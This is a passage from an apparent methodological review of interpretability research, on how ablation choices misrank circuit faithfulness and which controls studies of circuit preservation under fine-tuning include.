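The table somewhat overstates the problem. Because resampling defines the better circuit, the other two columns partly measure disagreement between ablation methods, and resampling isn't necessarily the right method. With resampling, half of the misranked pairs of published circuits differed by at most one percentage point, which is three answers out of 300 (three runs for each prompt), so many of these misrankings could be noise. With zero ablation, the median difference was 14 points, so it often ranked a circuit higher even though that circuit did much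 worse under resampling.

Circuits from automatic searches had the same problem. Across the four published tasks, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 18.0% of pairs with resampling ablation, 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation. Changing the metric mattered much less. With resampling, the rate was 16.4% for logit differences and 17.6% for probability differences. A search guided by faithfulness could therefore find a different circuit just because the researcher chose another ablation method.

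Geng and colleagues think the misranking happens because the remaining components receive unfamiliar inputs. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the signals that the intact model would have supplied. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so it would help to know how often similar restorations reverse a correct ranking.

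Fine-tuning also changes the average activations used to replace components outside the circuit. If researchers use each model's own averages, Llama's 72 circuit entries receive different inputs in Goat than in Llama. Part of their improvement from 0.66 to 0.73 could then come from better inputs rather than better heads. Using the same averages in both models would test this, but the resulting hybrid might behave like neither model.

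### Controls for a preservation study

To establish how much of a circuit survived, researchers need to know how similar two circuits are when the model has not changed and when the task is different. A simple measure would be

preserved share = (O_tuned − O_other) / (O_same − O_other)

where O_tuned is the overlap before and after fine-tuning, O_same the overlap between repeated searches of one model, and O_other the overlap between circuits for different tasks. If these were 0.60, 0.75 and 0.45, the preserved share would be one half. The measure is useful only if O_same is clearly larger than O_other, and only if all the circuits have about the same size and come from the same search method.

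Random circuits used as a baseline should match the real one in size, layers and component types. Running each circuit in both the pretrained and fine-tuned models tests whether the shared components are enough to do the task.

The table shows which controls the main studies include. A dash means that the control is not among a study's main results.

| Study | Repeated search in an unchanged model | Random circuits of equal size | Circuits for other tasks | Both directions |
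|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues, box task | – | yes, matched by token position | – | yes |
| Chhabra and colleagues, GPT-2 small | – | – | – | original circuit in fine-tuned model only |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues, arithmetic | partly, with altered problems | – | overlap only | – |
| Park and colleagues, reasoning | – | – | yes, a trivia circuit | yes, by ablation |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues, science questions | – | – | – | – |
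| Kong and colleagues, diffusion models | – | random components, on one task | – | – |

The lack of repeated searches most weakens claims that fine-tuning changed a circuit. Wang, Hu and colleagues came closest to addressing this with their robustness scores. For claims that fine-tuning preserved a circuit, comparisons with circuits for other tasks matter more. Llama's box circuit overlaps with Goat's far more than expected by chance, but a Llama circuit for another task might also share many heads with Goat's box circuit.

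Repeating a circuit search by hand, as the box study would require, is a lot of work, but gradient-based searches take little compute. EAP-IG needs about five forward and backward passes over the data, and in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, measuring a circuit's faithfulness took longer than finding the circuit.
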